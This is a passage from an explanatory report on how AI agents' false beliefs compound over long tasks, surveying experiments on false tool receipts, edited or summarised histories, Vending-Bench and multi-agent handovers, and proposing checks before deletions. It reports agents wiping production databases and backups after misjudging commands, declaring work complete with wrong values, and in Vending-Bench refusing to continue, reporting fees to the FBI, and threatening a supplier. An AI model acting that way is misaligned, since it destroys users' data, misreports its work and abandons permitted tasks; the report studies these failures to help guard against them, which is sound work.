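| GPT-4o | −41.5 | +18.5 | 60.0 (41.5 to 79.2) |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.5 | +3.1 | 1.5 (−6.9 to 10.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −7.7 | +7.7 | 15.4 (3.9 to 27.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −43.9 | +16.2 | 60.0 (44.6 to 76.2) |
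| Grok 4.6 | −28.6 | +15.1 | 43.7 (28.6 to 59.5) |

Seven of the eight intervals exclude zero. At the stricter 97.5% level that the researchers used for their main result, GPT-5's interval also includes zero, leaving six. The models also differ in how well they do the tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank how easily each model is misled. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 16% to 28% of its runs, which left less room for a false receipt to lower its score.

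GPT-4o mini is the exception. It repeated the original call in more than half of its runs whatever the receipt and the database contained, which would make sense if it was ignoring the receipt. GPT-4o belongs to the same generation and showed one of the largest effects, so the model's age doesn't explain this.

### Whether the agents checked the database

An agent that always checked the database would do equally well whether the receipt was true or false. An agent that trusted every receipt would never redo a write after a success message. Most of the models were between these two extremes.

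Pakhomov and colleagues counted how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 resent the original request. After a success receipt, the agents did so in 53% of runs when the write was missing from the database and in 10% when it was present. The receipt's text was identical in both cases, so the difference must come from something the agents saw in the database afterwards. This means that in many runs they discovered the receipt was false. In nearly half of the runs with a missing write, however, they did not repeat the request, although some may have made the change in another way.

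Claude Sonnet 5 also relied heavily on the receipt. After a failure receipt, it repeated the request in 91% of runs when the write was missing and in 53% when the write was already there. GPT-5.5 did so in 46% and 16% of runs, about the same as after a success receipt (51% and 16%).

By this measure, GPT-5.5 relied on the database rather than the receipt, yet a false success receipt still cut its success rate from 67% to 41%. A second count may explain part of the drop. In 40 of the 65 tasks, the original call had added a row to the database. When that row was missing, GPT-5.5 restored an exact copy in 70% of runs after a failure receipt and in 54% after a success receipt. It may therefore have redone the work more often after a failure receipt, but with a request different enough that the first count did not include it. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only a possible explanation.

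False failure receipts caused a different problem by making duplicate writes more common. When the row already existed, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a second copy in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 19% and 11%. Duplicating a payment would charge the customer twice, which is more serious than duplicating an email draft.

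Agents in ordinary use may check less often than these did. Each run continued in a fresh programming session without the earlier variables, so the researchers told the agent to "obtain any values you need again". That instruction probably led to some queries that an uninterrupted agent would not have made.

The wording of the receipts may also have contributed. The failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed, while the success message was a routine confirmation, sometimes with an identifier. The failure message's wording could make an agent more inclined to repeat a write, whether or not the message was true.

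Other research suggests that the text a failed tool returns can strongly affect whether an agent fabricates an answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same tool failed at the same point but returned different text. A DeepSeek model gave fabricated answers in 25% of runs after a misleading partial result and in none after an explicit denial. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model. The zero row count in the constructed example is more like the partial result than the denial.

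### The correct value in the wrong place

The AgentCE-Bench experiment keeps the world fixed and changes the record. It uses 319 runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna, frozen about two-thirds of the way through the task. In each, the agent had put a wrong value in the grid and received a receipt confirming it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from four versions of the record. In every case, the wrong value was still in the grid when they took over.

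The score is the share of the next three unfinished squares that held the correct value at the end. A square with a wrong value counts as unfinished, so the square with the original mistake was usually one of the three.

| Version of the record | What the agent read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Its call setting the wrong value, and the receipt | 50.1% |
| Cleaned | The same call and receipt, altered to show the correct value | 43.7% |
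| Neutral note | The unedited record, followed by a message with no information | 50.6% |
| Truthful note | The unedited record, followed by a message identifying the mistake and giving the correct value | 65.8% |

The neutral note controls for the effect of adding a message of the same length, and it made no detectable difference. The truthful note raised the score by 15 points compared with the neutral one, while the cleaned record lowered it by 6 points compared with the unedited one. The two effects differ by 22 points (95% interval 18 to 25), although both edits gave the agent the same correct value.

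The agents filled in fewer squares correctly with the cleaned record than with the unedited one, which simple copying cannot explain. Language models often reuse text already in front of them, and the agent's own call contained the correct value in the cleaned record but the wrong one in the unedited record. Copying alone should therefore have led to more correct squares with the cleaned record.

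Of the 6.4 points lost, 2.3 came from the altered square and 4.1 from the others, which the edit did not mention. Presumably the agent treats the square in the cleaned record as finished and never returns to it, but that would explain only the loss on that square. Pakhomov and colleagues say they have no mechanism for the loss on the others.

A follow-up makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers also corrected the grid, so that the cleaned record was true. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer did detectably worse with the cleaned record, but GPT-5.5 still lost 5.5 points, compared with 6.0 when the grid was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 7.5 points, compared with 11.6. For these two OpenAI models, most of the harm from cleaning therefore cannot be due to the record being false. Perhaps seeing a wrong value leads them to check the rest of the grid, but nobody has tested this. The interaction between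 record and world was only 3.9 points, averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so AppWorld provides much better evidence that a mismatch is harmful in itself.

A more complicated control supports the idea that agents use the record to decide where work remains. The researchers repaired one square and falsely recorded success either at that square or at a different one. The agents did 4.6 points better on the remaining squares when the false record was for the repaired square. The evidence is fragile because about 6% of the planned runs are missing and the effect came almost entirely from the later of the two tested squares.

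The benefit of the truthful note also depended largely on its including the correct value, which real systems often lack. A note giving only the correct value produced most of the gain, while one stating only that a value was wrong had no detectable effect. Software that warns an agent about a mistake may therefore achieve little unless it can also supply the correct state or tell the agent where to find it.

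Part of the truthful note's advantage may come from its arriving as a message from the user. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which models' rate of correcting a wrong claim was 23 to 93 points higher when the claim appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning. If this also applies to agents, they may be especially slow to question a mistaken statement of their own, such as "all read-only".

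The limit of 24 steps per run is a smaller concern. It could have distorted the comparison, because agents reached it in 80% of runs with the cleaned record and in 60% with the truthful note. But the gap was already 26 points after six steps, when more than 92% of the runs were still going, and it shrank later as more runs finished.

### From missing writes to deleted data

An agent's record can disagree with the world without researchers causing the mismatch. In 37% of grid runs, for example, the agent declared completion with a confirmed wrong value still in place. On AppWorld, however, the researchers created every mismatch.

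All the models except GPT-5.5 on AppWorld were continuing another model's work, so the experiments apply most directly to handovers. An agent continuing its own run may trust the record more or less than these did. A technical fault stopped the preregistered analysis program for the AppWorld results from running, so the researchers wrote a replacement. A second, independently written program gave the same results, which makes a coding error unlikely.

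The main limitation of these experiments for studying cascades is that they measure failed tasks instead of damage. No agent had to decide whether to delete a backup. The duplicate rows come closest to damage, because a false statement about an earlier write led to an unwanted change. Agents might be more careful before an irreversible deletion, but these experiments didn't test this.

A direct test would freeze an agent just after its command emptied a disposable database. One version of its record would describe the command as a read-only check, and the other would correctly describe it as clearing the tables. With each version, the experimenters would ask the agent to tidy up storage while it had access to the backups. The difference in how often agents deleted the backups would measure the effect of the false belief, which can't be measured from the incident reports.

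### Why removing a failed call can backfire

Developers have a reason to remove mistakes from an agent's record, because a failed call can make the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each failed call he calculated

G = log P(call before the attempt) − log P(same call after the failure)

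where P is the probability that the model writes that call next. A positive G means that recording the failure made a repeat less likely, which is what developers intend.

In simulated office tasks, the average was negative for all six models. In a choice among four calls, the probability of the one that had just failed rose from 6% to 54%. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. This made little difference, because the text of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect.

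This seems to conflict with the AgentCE-Bench result, where copying predicted the wrong outcome. Model size probably explains much of the difference, since Gumaan found weaker copying in the larger model of each family he compared. He also measured the next call, whereas Pakhomov and colleagues scored a run of up to 24 steps. But larger models still repeat calls. According to *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash made at least one identical repeat call in 30% to 45% of tasks on two benchmarks when it planned one step at a time, though that count does not show whether copying was the cause.

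Gumaan had one model with 500 million parameters attempt 24 tasks and counted how many of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting the failed call from the record made the results worse.

| Treatment of a failed call | Exact repeats among failed actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Add an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
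| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Keep the call but block the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |
| Delete the call and the error | 80% | 33% |

The model always chose the most likely next word, so the same record produced the same call every time. Deleting the failure restored the record from before the mistake, so the model made the same call again. Some random variation in its output would weaken this effect. With only 24 tasks, chance could easily explain the fall from 31% to 24% and the drops in tasks completed.

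The deleted call had presumably changed nothing, so the shortened record still described the world accurately, but it left out what the agent had already tried. To continue well, an agent therefore needs to know both the present state and which attempts led there.

### Summaries, repairs and handovers

Long tasks eventually produce more text than a model can read at once. Many agents deal with this by compaction, in which a language model replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested how well agents continue afterwards. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway through, and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary.

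The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models. The summaries may not have caused the whole drop. The agent had only as many steps left as the successful run had needed, so a single detour could use them up.

The effect of a later summary depended heavily on where the agent's progress was stored. On search tasks, which leave their findings in the record, success fell from 53% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 35% when it came three-quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, it rose from 64% to 86%. The agent's edits were already in the project's files, where it could read them. With only those files and no history or summary, it still completed 72% of the late-stage coding tasks.

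A destructive action removes that second source of information. After someone wipes a database, an agent that takes over can no longer read earlier progress from the tables, so it depends on the summary just when the summary is most likely to be wrong.

Chen and colleagues found that summaries led to failure in two ways. Some omitted information, and the agent repeated work until it ran out of steps. Others presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent stopped too early. The second kind could easily hide a cascade. If software had summarised the Wisp session as "checked production, no changes made", the summary would have kept the agent's false verdict and dropped the command, which was the only clue in the record that the verdict was wrong.

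*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with the original history at 590 points in AppWorld tasks. Agents working from a summary repeated earlier calls more often and made more calls that the app rejected, about 11 extra per 100 runs at the first step alone. They also had trouble recognising that they had finished. At the last decision before the end of a run, agents with the shortest summaries stopped in 45% of samples, compared with 67% for agents with the full history.

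Min and colleagues recreated the state at each of the 590 points by rerunning the recorded commands but, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, did not measure whether the result matched the original. A mismatch would add further errors, though it would probably affect both versions of the history.

These results suggest that software should keep claims separate from evidence when it shortens a record. For a risky command, that means preserving its exact text, what the tool returned, and whether anyone later checked the effect. Pakhomov and colleagues recommend using frozen states to test any method of summarising, repairing or handing over a history before relying on it. They tested single edits, not a complete system for any of these jobs.

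A repair that rewinds only the agent's record is especially risky. In the DataTalks.Club incident, removing the first `terraform apply` from the agent's history would have left the duplicate resources running in the cloud, with no record of where they came from. Software that rewinds the record and the system together avoids this problem if it can restore everything the agent changed.

Giving an agent an accurate history does not remove inherited damage either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the code from earlier repairs.

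Summaries can also lose the instructions that would prevent a destructive step. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines 44 real sessions in which a language model identified 269 user requirements. The summaries kept about 81% of the requirements, but they dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often work out what it was building from the unfinished product, but it cannot tell from a hosting account that the user had told it to leave the backups alone.

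The loss varies greatly between models. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The summarising prompt for both models included an explicit instruction to keep the user's constraints. The losses grew with each further summary.

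## How errors compound over many steps

In a long task, an agent has more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake has more time to cause others. The simplest calculation accounts only for the number of chances.

### Independent errors

Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, regardless of what happened before. The chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. There is also a 37% chance that exactly one step fails and a 26% chance that two or more do.

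Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to find how long a task an agent can complete. If p is the reliability per step and s is the success rate someone wants, the longest task is about

ln(s) / ln(p) steps

| Reliability per step | Chance that 100 steps all succeed | Task length with an even chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Under 0.01% | 7 steps |
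| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress.

They present the formula as an illustration, because it assumes that reliability stays constant and that agents never correct a mistake. It overestimates reliability if one mistake makes the next more likely, and underestimates it if agents repair many of their mistakes. It also counts a misspelt heading and a wiped database as equal failures, so it doesn't show how much damage a mistake does, which we need to know to study cascades.

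### When one slip spoils every later step

The best-known explanation of how errors compound comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task, such as driving in a racing game, by copying an expert's demonstrations. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) explains why such programs can do badly on long tasks. The program learns from situations the expert reached, but when it drives, its own actions determine what it sees next. After one wrong turn it may be on a stretch of road that no demonstration covered, and it may then get every later step wrong.

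Suppose the task has T steps, each wrong step costs at most 1, and the program slips with probability ε in situations the expert would reach. A slip at the first step can spoil all T steps, a slip at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives an expected extra cost of at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

which is never more than T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result in that form and note that the cost really does grow with the square of T in some problems. In those problems, a task twice as long costs about four times as much, provided slips are rare.

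They also prove a lower bound on performance that is much more encouraging. The extra cost is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to T, under two conditions:

- ε is the program's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, including any trouble it has caused.
- If the program takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over, the mistake adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the task.

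The proof starts with a run that the expert performs alone, then replaces the expert's actions with the program's, one at a time. Each new action is wrong with probability ε, and a wrong action adds at most u to the cost, so after T replacements the total extra cost is at most uTε. The value of u is small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps, but if recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, and the cost may again grow with the square of the task length.

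The next table uses an assumed error rate of one per 1,000 steps. In the middle column, the first error spoils every later step. In the last column, each error wastes three steps.

| Task length | Expected spoiled steps without repair | Expected spoiled steps with quick repair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 200 steps | 18.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 steps | 368 | 3 |

Growth without repair slows on the longest task because a run can't have more spoiled steps than it has steps.

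For an agent that manages a database, u depends on the system as well as the agent. A skilled operator who takes over just after a wipe can restore the data if there is a good backup. Without one, the operator's skill makes little difference. An agent that deletes the backups therefore makes its earlier mistake harder to repair, even if it makes no further mistakes.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. Given the correct previous item, it is wrong 1% of the time. When it works from its own previous output, it can get about 29 of 100 items wrong, because a wrong prediction leads to more wrong ones until a second slip cancels the first. An agent that relies on its own statement that a command changed nothing is in a similar position.

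One remedy for compounding errors is DAgger, in which researchers let the program run, ask an expert what to do in the situations it reached, and add those answers to the training data. By the same logic, for an agent to respond well after wiping a database, it probably needs training on situations where it has done so.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

Even a program that learns only from recordings can avoid quadratic growth in its errors. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied programs trained to give the expert's recorded actions a high probability. This method, called log loss, is also how language models first learn to predict text.

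The analysis bounds the chance that the program departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of adding up the chances for each step. If that chance is q and such a run loses at most T, the expected loss is at most qT. For a fixed number of demonstrations, q need not rise as the task gets longer, so the loss grows only in proportion to T.

This assumes that the program can behave exactly as the expert does and that it uses the same learned parameters at every step instead of a separate rule for each one. It also assumes that the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation.

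| Expert and program | What the task rewards | Growth of the loss with task length |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | A total that stays within a fixed range | None |
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | Every step | Linear |
| Deterministic expert, separate rule for each step | Every step | Quadratic |
| Expert whose choices vary | Every step | Quadratic in general, linear if mistakes are recoverable |

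Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in the first row on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As they lengthened the tasks, the program's loss relative to the expert stayed level or fell slightly.

The result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's, because T²ε is still the worst case if the error rate per step is fixed. Foster and colleagues show that suitable training can make errors rarer as tasks get longer, so their combined effect grows more slowly. But this requires demonstrations of equally long tasks. A company may give an agent a job unlike anything in its training, and people who maintain servers don't always respond to the same situation in the same way. The favourable rows of the table therefore offer little reassurance about such a job.

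It is also easy to blame compounding for failures with other causes. Robots often carry out several planned actions before looking again, which is commonly thought to help because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found that compounding mattered, but that memory mattered more in their tests. The experts drew on what had happened earlier, while the robots typically saw only the last frame or two. Robots with a long enough memory did best when they looked again after every action. Similarly, an agent that fails late in a task may have lost an instruction from its record without making any earlier mistake.

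### A false belief that lasts until the agent notices it

A simple model can separate how long a false belief lasts from how often the agent destroys something in the meantime. Both matter in a cascade, and the results so far do not separate them.

Suppose an agent has just acquired a false belief about the system. At each step it acts, and afterwards it has a probability r of noticing that the belief is wrong. A share d of its steps is destructive. If r is the same at every step, the belief lasts 1/r steps on average, so the expected number of destructive steps taken under it is

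d × (1/r) = d/r

With d = 0.05, one step in twenty is destructive.

| Chance of noticing at each step (r) | Average duration of the belief | Expected destructive steps (d/r) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 0.25 | 21% |
| 0.02 | 50 steps | 2.5 | 72% |

The chance of at least one destructive step is often the more useful figure, because deleting the last copy of the data even once loses it permanently.

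These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured d and r for agents in ordinary use. The model also assumes that both stay constant and that the task doesn't end first. If only 20 steps remain, for example, the expected number at r = 0.02 falls from 2.5 to about 0.8.

A false belief may change both d and r. In the constructed example, the belief that the database never held data makes the agent more likely to delete the backups, which raises d. Once the backups are gone, the agent is less likely to discover its mistake, which lowers r.

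Some false beliefs are also much harder to notice than others, so an agent that quickly notices most of its mistakes can still do a lot of damage through the few it misses. Suppose half of an agent's false beliefs have r = 0.2 and the other half have r = 0.02. The first half lead to an average of 0.25 destructive steps per belief and the second half to 2.5, so the overall average is about 1.4. The beliefs that are hard to notice account for nine-tenths of the destructive steps. Calculating from the average r of 0.11 would give only 0.45 destructive steps per belief.

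### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that reliability stays constant, using a task that requires no planning and provides all the necessary information. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

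The study tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though the researchers counted each mistake only once. If a model added the right number to a wrong total, they marked that turn as correct.

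The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the record or from the mistakes in it. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length did some harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its record already contains its own errors.

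Larger models handled long tasks better but still showed self-conditioning. Three of the largest, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but became less accurate as the researchers added errors to it. This is probably because language models tend to continue the pattern in their context, which here included wrong answers.

Earlier errors did not reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not prevent the drop in accuracy, and asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

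Reasoning models could also do much more in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even very large models could not add more than six.

This result is encouraging for arithmetic, but it may not carry over to a damaged database. The Qwen3 reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, and they didn't need to, because the word list and every word named so far were still in the record and the correct total could always be recomputed. An agent that has wiped a database can't recover the lost rows by reasoning about its record. It has to inspect the system, where the evidence may no longer exist.

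Sinha and colleagues found the largest losses when the share of errors was high, but an agent's record just after a wipe may contain a hundred correct steps and one false statement. Self-conditioning therefore probably explains why errors multiply in a run that already has many better than it explains a single confident deletion. Sinha and colleagues do report the effect in more realistic tests, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

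Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents did worse after someone cleaned the mistakes out of their records. In most of those experiments, the error was still in the grid the agent was working on, so the cleaned record no longer matched the grid. The adding task has no outside system, so correcting the history makes it true. This difference may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict.

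### A vending machine and a misread delivery date

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents in runs long enough for a false belief to lead to larger errors. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine business with $500 in cash and a fee of $2 a day. The agent emailed suppliers to order goods, which arrived a few days later, and instructed a second agent to stock the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

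The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once. But Claude sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that went wrong.

Many of the failed runs began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's confirmation, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, but they often came later that day. The second agent tried to stock the machine and reported an error because the goods weren't there. Waiting for the delivery email or checking the inventory again would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for more complicated explanations.

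In Claude's shortest run, the agent also misread the rules and thought the business would fail after ten days without sales. It decided to close the business, although the simulation had no way to do that. When the $2 fee kept appearing, the agent reported it to the FBI as theft instead of concluding that the business was still open. It then refused to continue, with most of its starting money unspent.

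The continuing charges were good evidence that the agent was wrong, but it reinterpreted them to fit its existing belief. In the d/r model, each charge was an opportunity to notice the mistake, and the false belief made the agent less likely to notice it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. Its emails first gave the supplier 30 days' notice of legal action, and eventually one second's notice. It demanded $30,926.50, although the goods had arrived.

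Some runs recovered. At message 245 of one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred that the goods had arrived, because a delivery email it had already read was dated after its attempt to restock. It then stocked the machine and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson argue that the agents did not fail just because their memory filled up. Each agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) of its history. Across nine models, the correlation between the day this memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. This is weak evidence because the low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and would not have filled its memory until day 111, on average. Without it, the correlation is about 0.81. That higher correlation is also hard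 to interpret, since a model that writes more each day will fill its memory earlier and may reach any other point in its run earlier too.

Results for individual models are better evidence of whether a full memory causes these failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, before its memory filled up on day 32. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse. A full memory may have contributed to some failures, but it can't explain why an agent misread a delivery date in the second week.

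All these models are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, has since lengthened the test to a simulated year and added a version in which several agents compete. It also points out that it is hard to tell from final results why an agent succeeded or failed. Newer agents could finish with a higher balance because they misread fewer deliveries, notice their mistakes sooner, or negotiate better prices.

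### Errors with and without a warning

A test of much newer models suggests that a clear error message makes a large difference. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 14 agents, each running on a different model, into a shared online survival game for seven hours. The agents had to find food, make equipment, fight monsters and build houses. They all connected to the game through the same software, and the researchers scored them from the server's records rather than the agents' own claims.

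Most agents eventually recovered after receiving an error from the game. Every agent that ran out of food managed to feed itself, and every builder that had a site rejected later found a valid one. Recovery could be slow, though. The agent running on MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections for invalid sites and succeeded with only seven such commands. An agent can notice an error without understanding it. The vending machine agents also received error messages, but drew the wrong conclusions from them.

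The agents did worse when no message prompted them. The clearest example is a door lock. The game's housing guide explains on a single page how to build a shelter from 37 parts and then fit a lock, which takes two pieces of wood and one of stone. Five agents built all 37 parts, but only three fitted the lock. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities once the parts counter showed 37 out of 37. The counter was accurate but did not include the lock. The two agents seem to have taken it to mean that the house was finished, much as agents in other tests read too much into a success receipt.

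Lin and colleagues also mention agents that cooked only one kind of meal or entered dungeons without full armour. These are weaker examples, because an agent may know that its armour is incomplete and take the risk. The agents also competed in the same world in a single run, and the tasks without error messages differed from the others in many ways. A proper comparison would give agents the same mistake with and without a message, as the experiments with false receipts did. *ASIWorld* is better evidence that very capable models still overlook unprompted steps than of how much a warning helps.

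### When one agent's mistake becomes another's starting point

Companies increasingly divide work between several agents, and a false belief can then outlive the run that produced it. Suppose one agent wipes a database and reports that it is unused, and a second agent, which manages storage, reads the report and deletes the backups. The second agent is less likely to notice the mistake because it never saw the command that caused the wipe. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this kind of spread a cascading reliability failure. They also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently. Their report identifies possible failures but does not measure how common they are. Independent checks matter because three reviewers who each miss a mistake 20% of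 the time will all miss it only 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent. If they all rely on the same false report, that figure could be as high as 20%, so a second agent helps most when it examines the system for itself.

### Longer tasks and silent slips

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2024. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and tracks the length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 estimate that this length doubles every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) accept the growth as a measured result but not a settled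 law, and note that researchers disagree about whether tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether the results apply to messier real work.

Gains of this size must mean that agents make mistakes less often, correct a larger share of them, or both. METR's measure doesn't separate the two, because a run that goes wrong and recovers counts as a success. We therefore can't assume that an agent's chance of noticing a mistake has stayed the same. The skills that help it avoid mistakes, such as reading a tool's output carefully, should also help it notice them.

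However, people tend to give better agents longer tasks. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, an agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 69-step task half the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes a 693-step task half the time. The expected number of errors is about 0.7 in both cases. The more reliable agent does ten times as much work for the same number of errors, but each error has, on average, more steps after it in which to do damage.

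Longer tasks may also lower the chance that a person notices an error. Alexey Grigorev was watching the agent work, so he saw that Terraform's plan was far too long. Few people will watch every command of a task that runs overnight.

The difference between visible and silent errors matters more as the visible ones become rarer. An agent can become very good at repairing failed commands and still almost certainly miss that a command it mistook for a comparison has emptied the database. Reducing the number of errors per step makes that accident less common but no easier to notice.

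## Detecting a false belief before the next destructive step

If an agent empties a database with a command it thinks only makes a comparison, it gets no error message, so something else has to reveal the mistake before the agent reaches the backups. The evidence may be in the system, in what the tools return, in the agent's record, or in the command it is about to run. Asking the agent to think again is unlikely to be enough. Chen and colleagues' survey of research on long tasks cites evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information.

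### Checking the system after a command

A read-back check is a fresh query after an action to see whether the action had the intended effect and no other. Unintended effects are harder to check for. An agent that has created a table can easily look for it, but an agent that thinks it has only compared two layouts has no reason to look for changes. In the constructed example, the software that runs the agent's commands would therefore have to start the check itself whenever a command uses the production credentials, whatever the agent believes the command does.

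Suppose this software counts the rows in the main tables before and after each such command, and gets 1.2 million and then zero. The earlier count shows that the tables held data before the command ran. It is too late to save the tables, but the agent no longer has a reason to delete the backups.

Counting rows exactly is slow on large tables, and customers add and remove rows while the agent works, so a practical alarm might go off only when a table loses more than half its rows. Row counts also miss data that a command overwrites. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built tests in which half of the harmful tools leave a file in place but replace its contents with a stub. A list of files would look the same before and after, so a check would have to compare the contents to detect the change.

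If nobody counted the rows beforehand, the agent needs a check whose result depends on which explanation is true.

| Check after the command | Expected result if nobody ever used the database | Expected result if the command wiped it | Separates the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the rows again | Zero | Zero | No |
| Compare the layout with the code | It matches | It matches | No |
| Open a backup from before the command | No rows | Rows | Yes |
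| Read last week's application logs | No customers | Customers | Yes |

The agent could also test its assumption about the command by creating a scratch database, adding ten rows, and running the same command with both addresses pointing to the scratch database. If the rows disappear, the command wipes the database it is given, and the agent has probably just emptied the real one. If the agent had run this test before touching production, it would not have wiped the database.

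### Conditions for a deletion

A team can also require the software to run certain checks before it lets an agent delete anything. The table shows four of these checks applied to the backups in the constructed example.

| Question | Answer from a fresh query | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Which system is this? | The production account | The strictest rules apply |
| What does it contain? | Thirty backups, with 1.2 million rows in the newest one made before the command | The agent's belief is wrong |
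| Who created it? | A nightly job, before the agent's session began | The agent is not clearing up its own files |
| Does a tested copy exist elsewhere? | No, because the live database is empty | The software refuses the deletion |

A copy counts as tested if someone has restored it and found the expected data inside. Requiring a tested copy would have saved the backups, even if nobody had discovered that the agent was wrong about the database.

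The software has to get the answers from the system, because an agent answering from its own record would repeat its mistake. The Wisp agent, for instance, would presumably have answered that its commands were all read-only. The software should also run the queries immediately before the deletion, because earlier answers may be out of date.

These conditions are lessons from the incidents, and the experiments described below test only parts of them. The copy requirement makes sense only for data that nobody can regenerate. Build files and caches usually have no second copy, so a rule that protected everything without one would stop an agent from doing ordinary cleanup.

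### Running the command somewhere reversible

Software can find out what a command does by running it where the result is easy to undo. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that does this for commands an agent types into a shell. It works in four steps:

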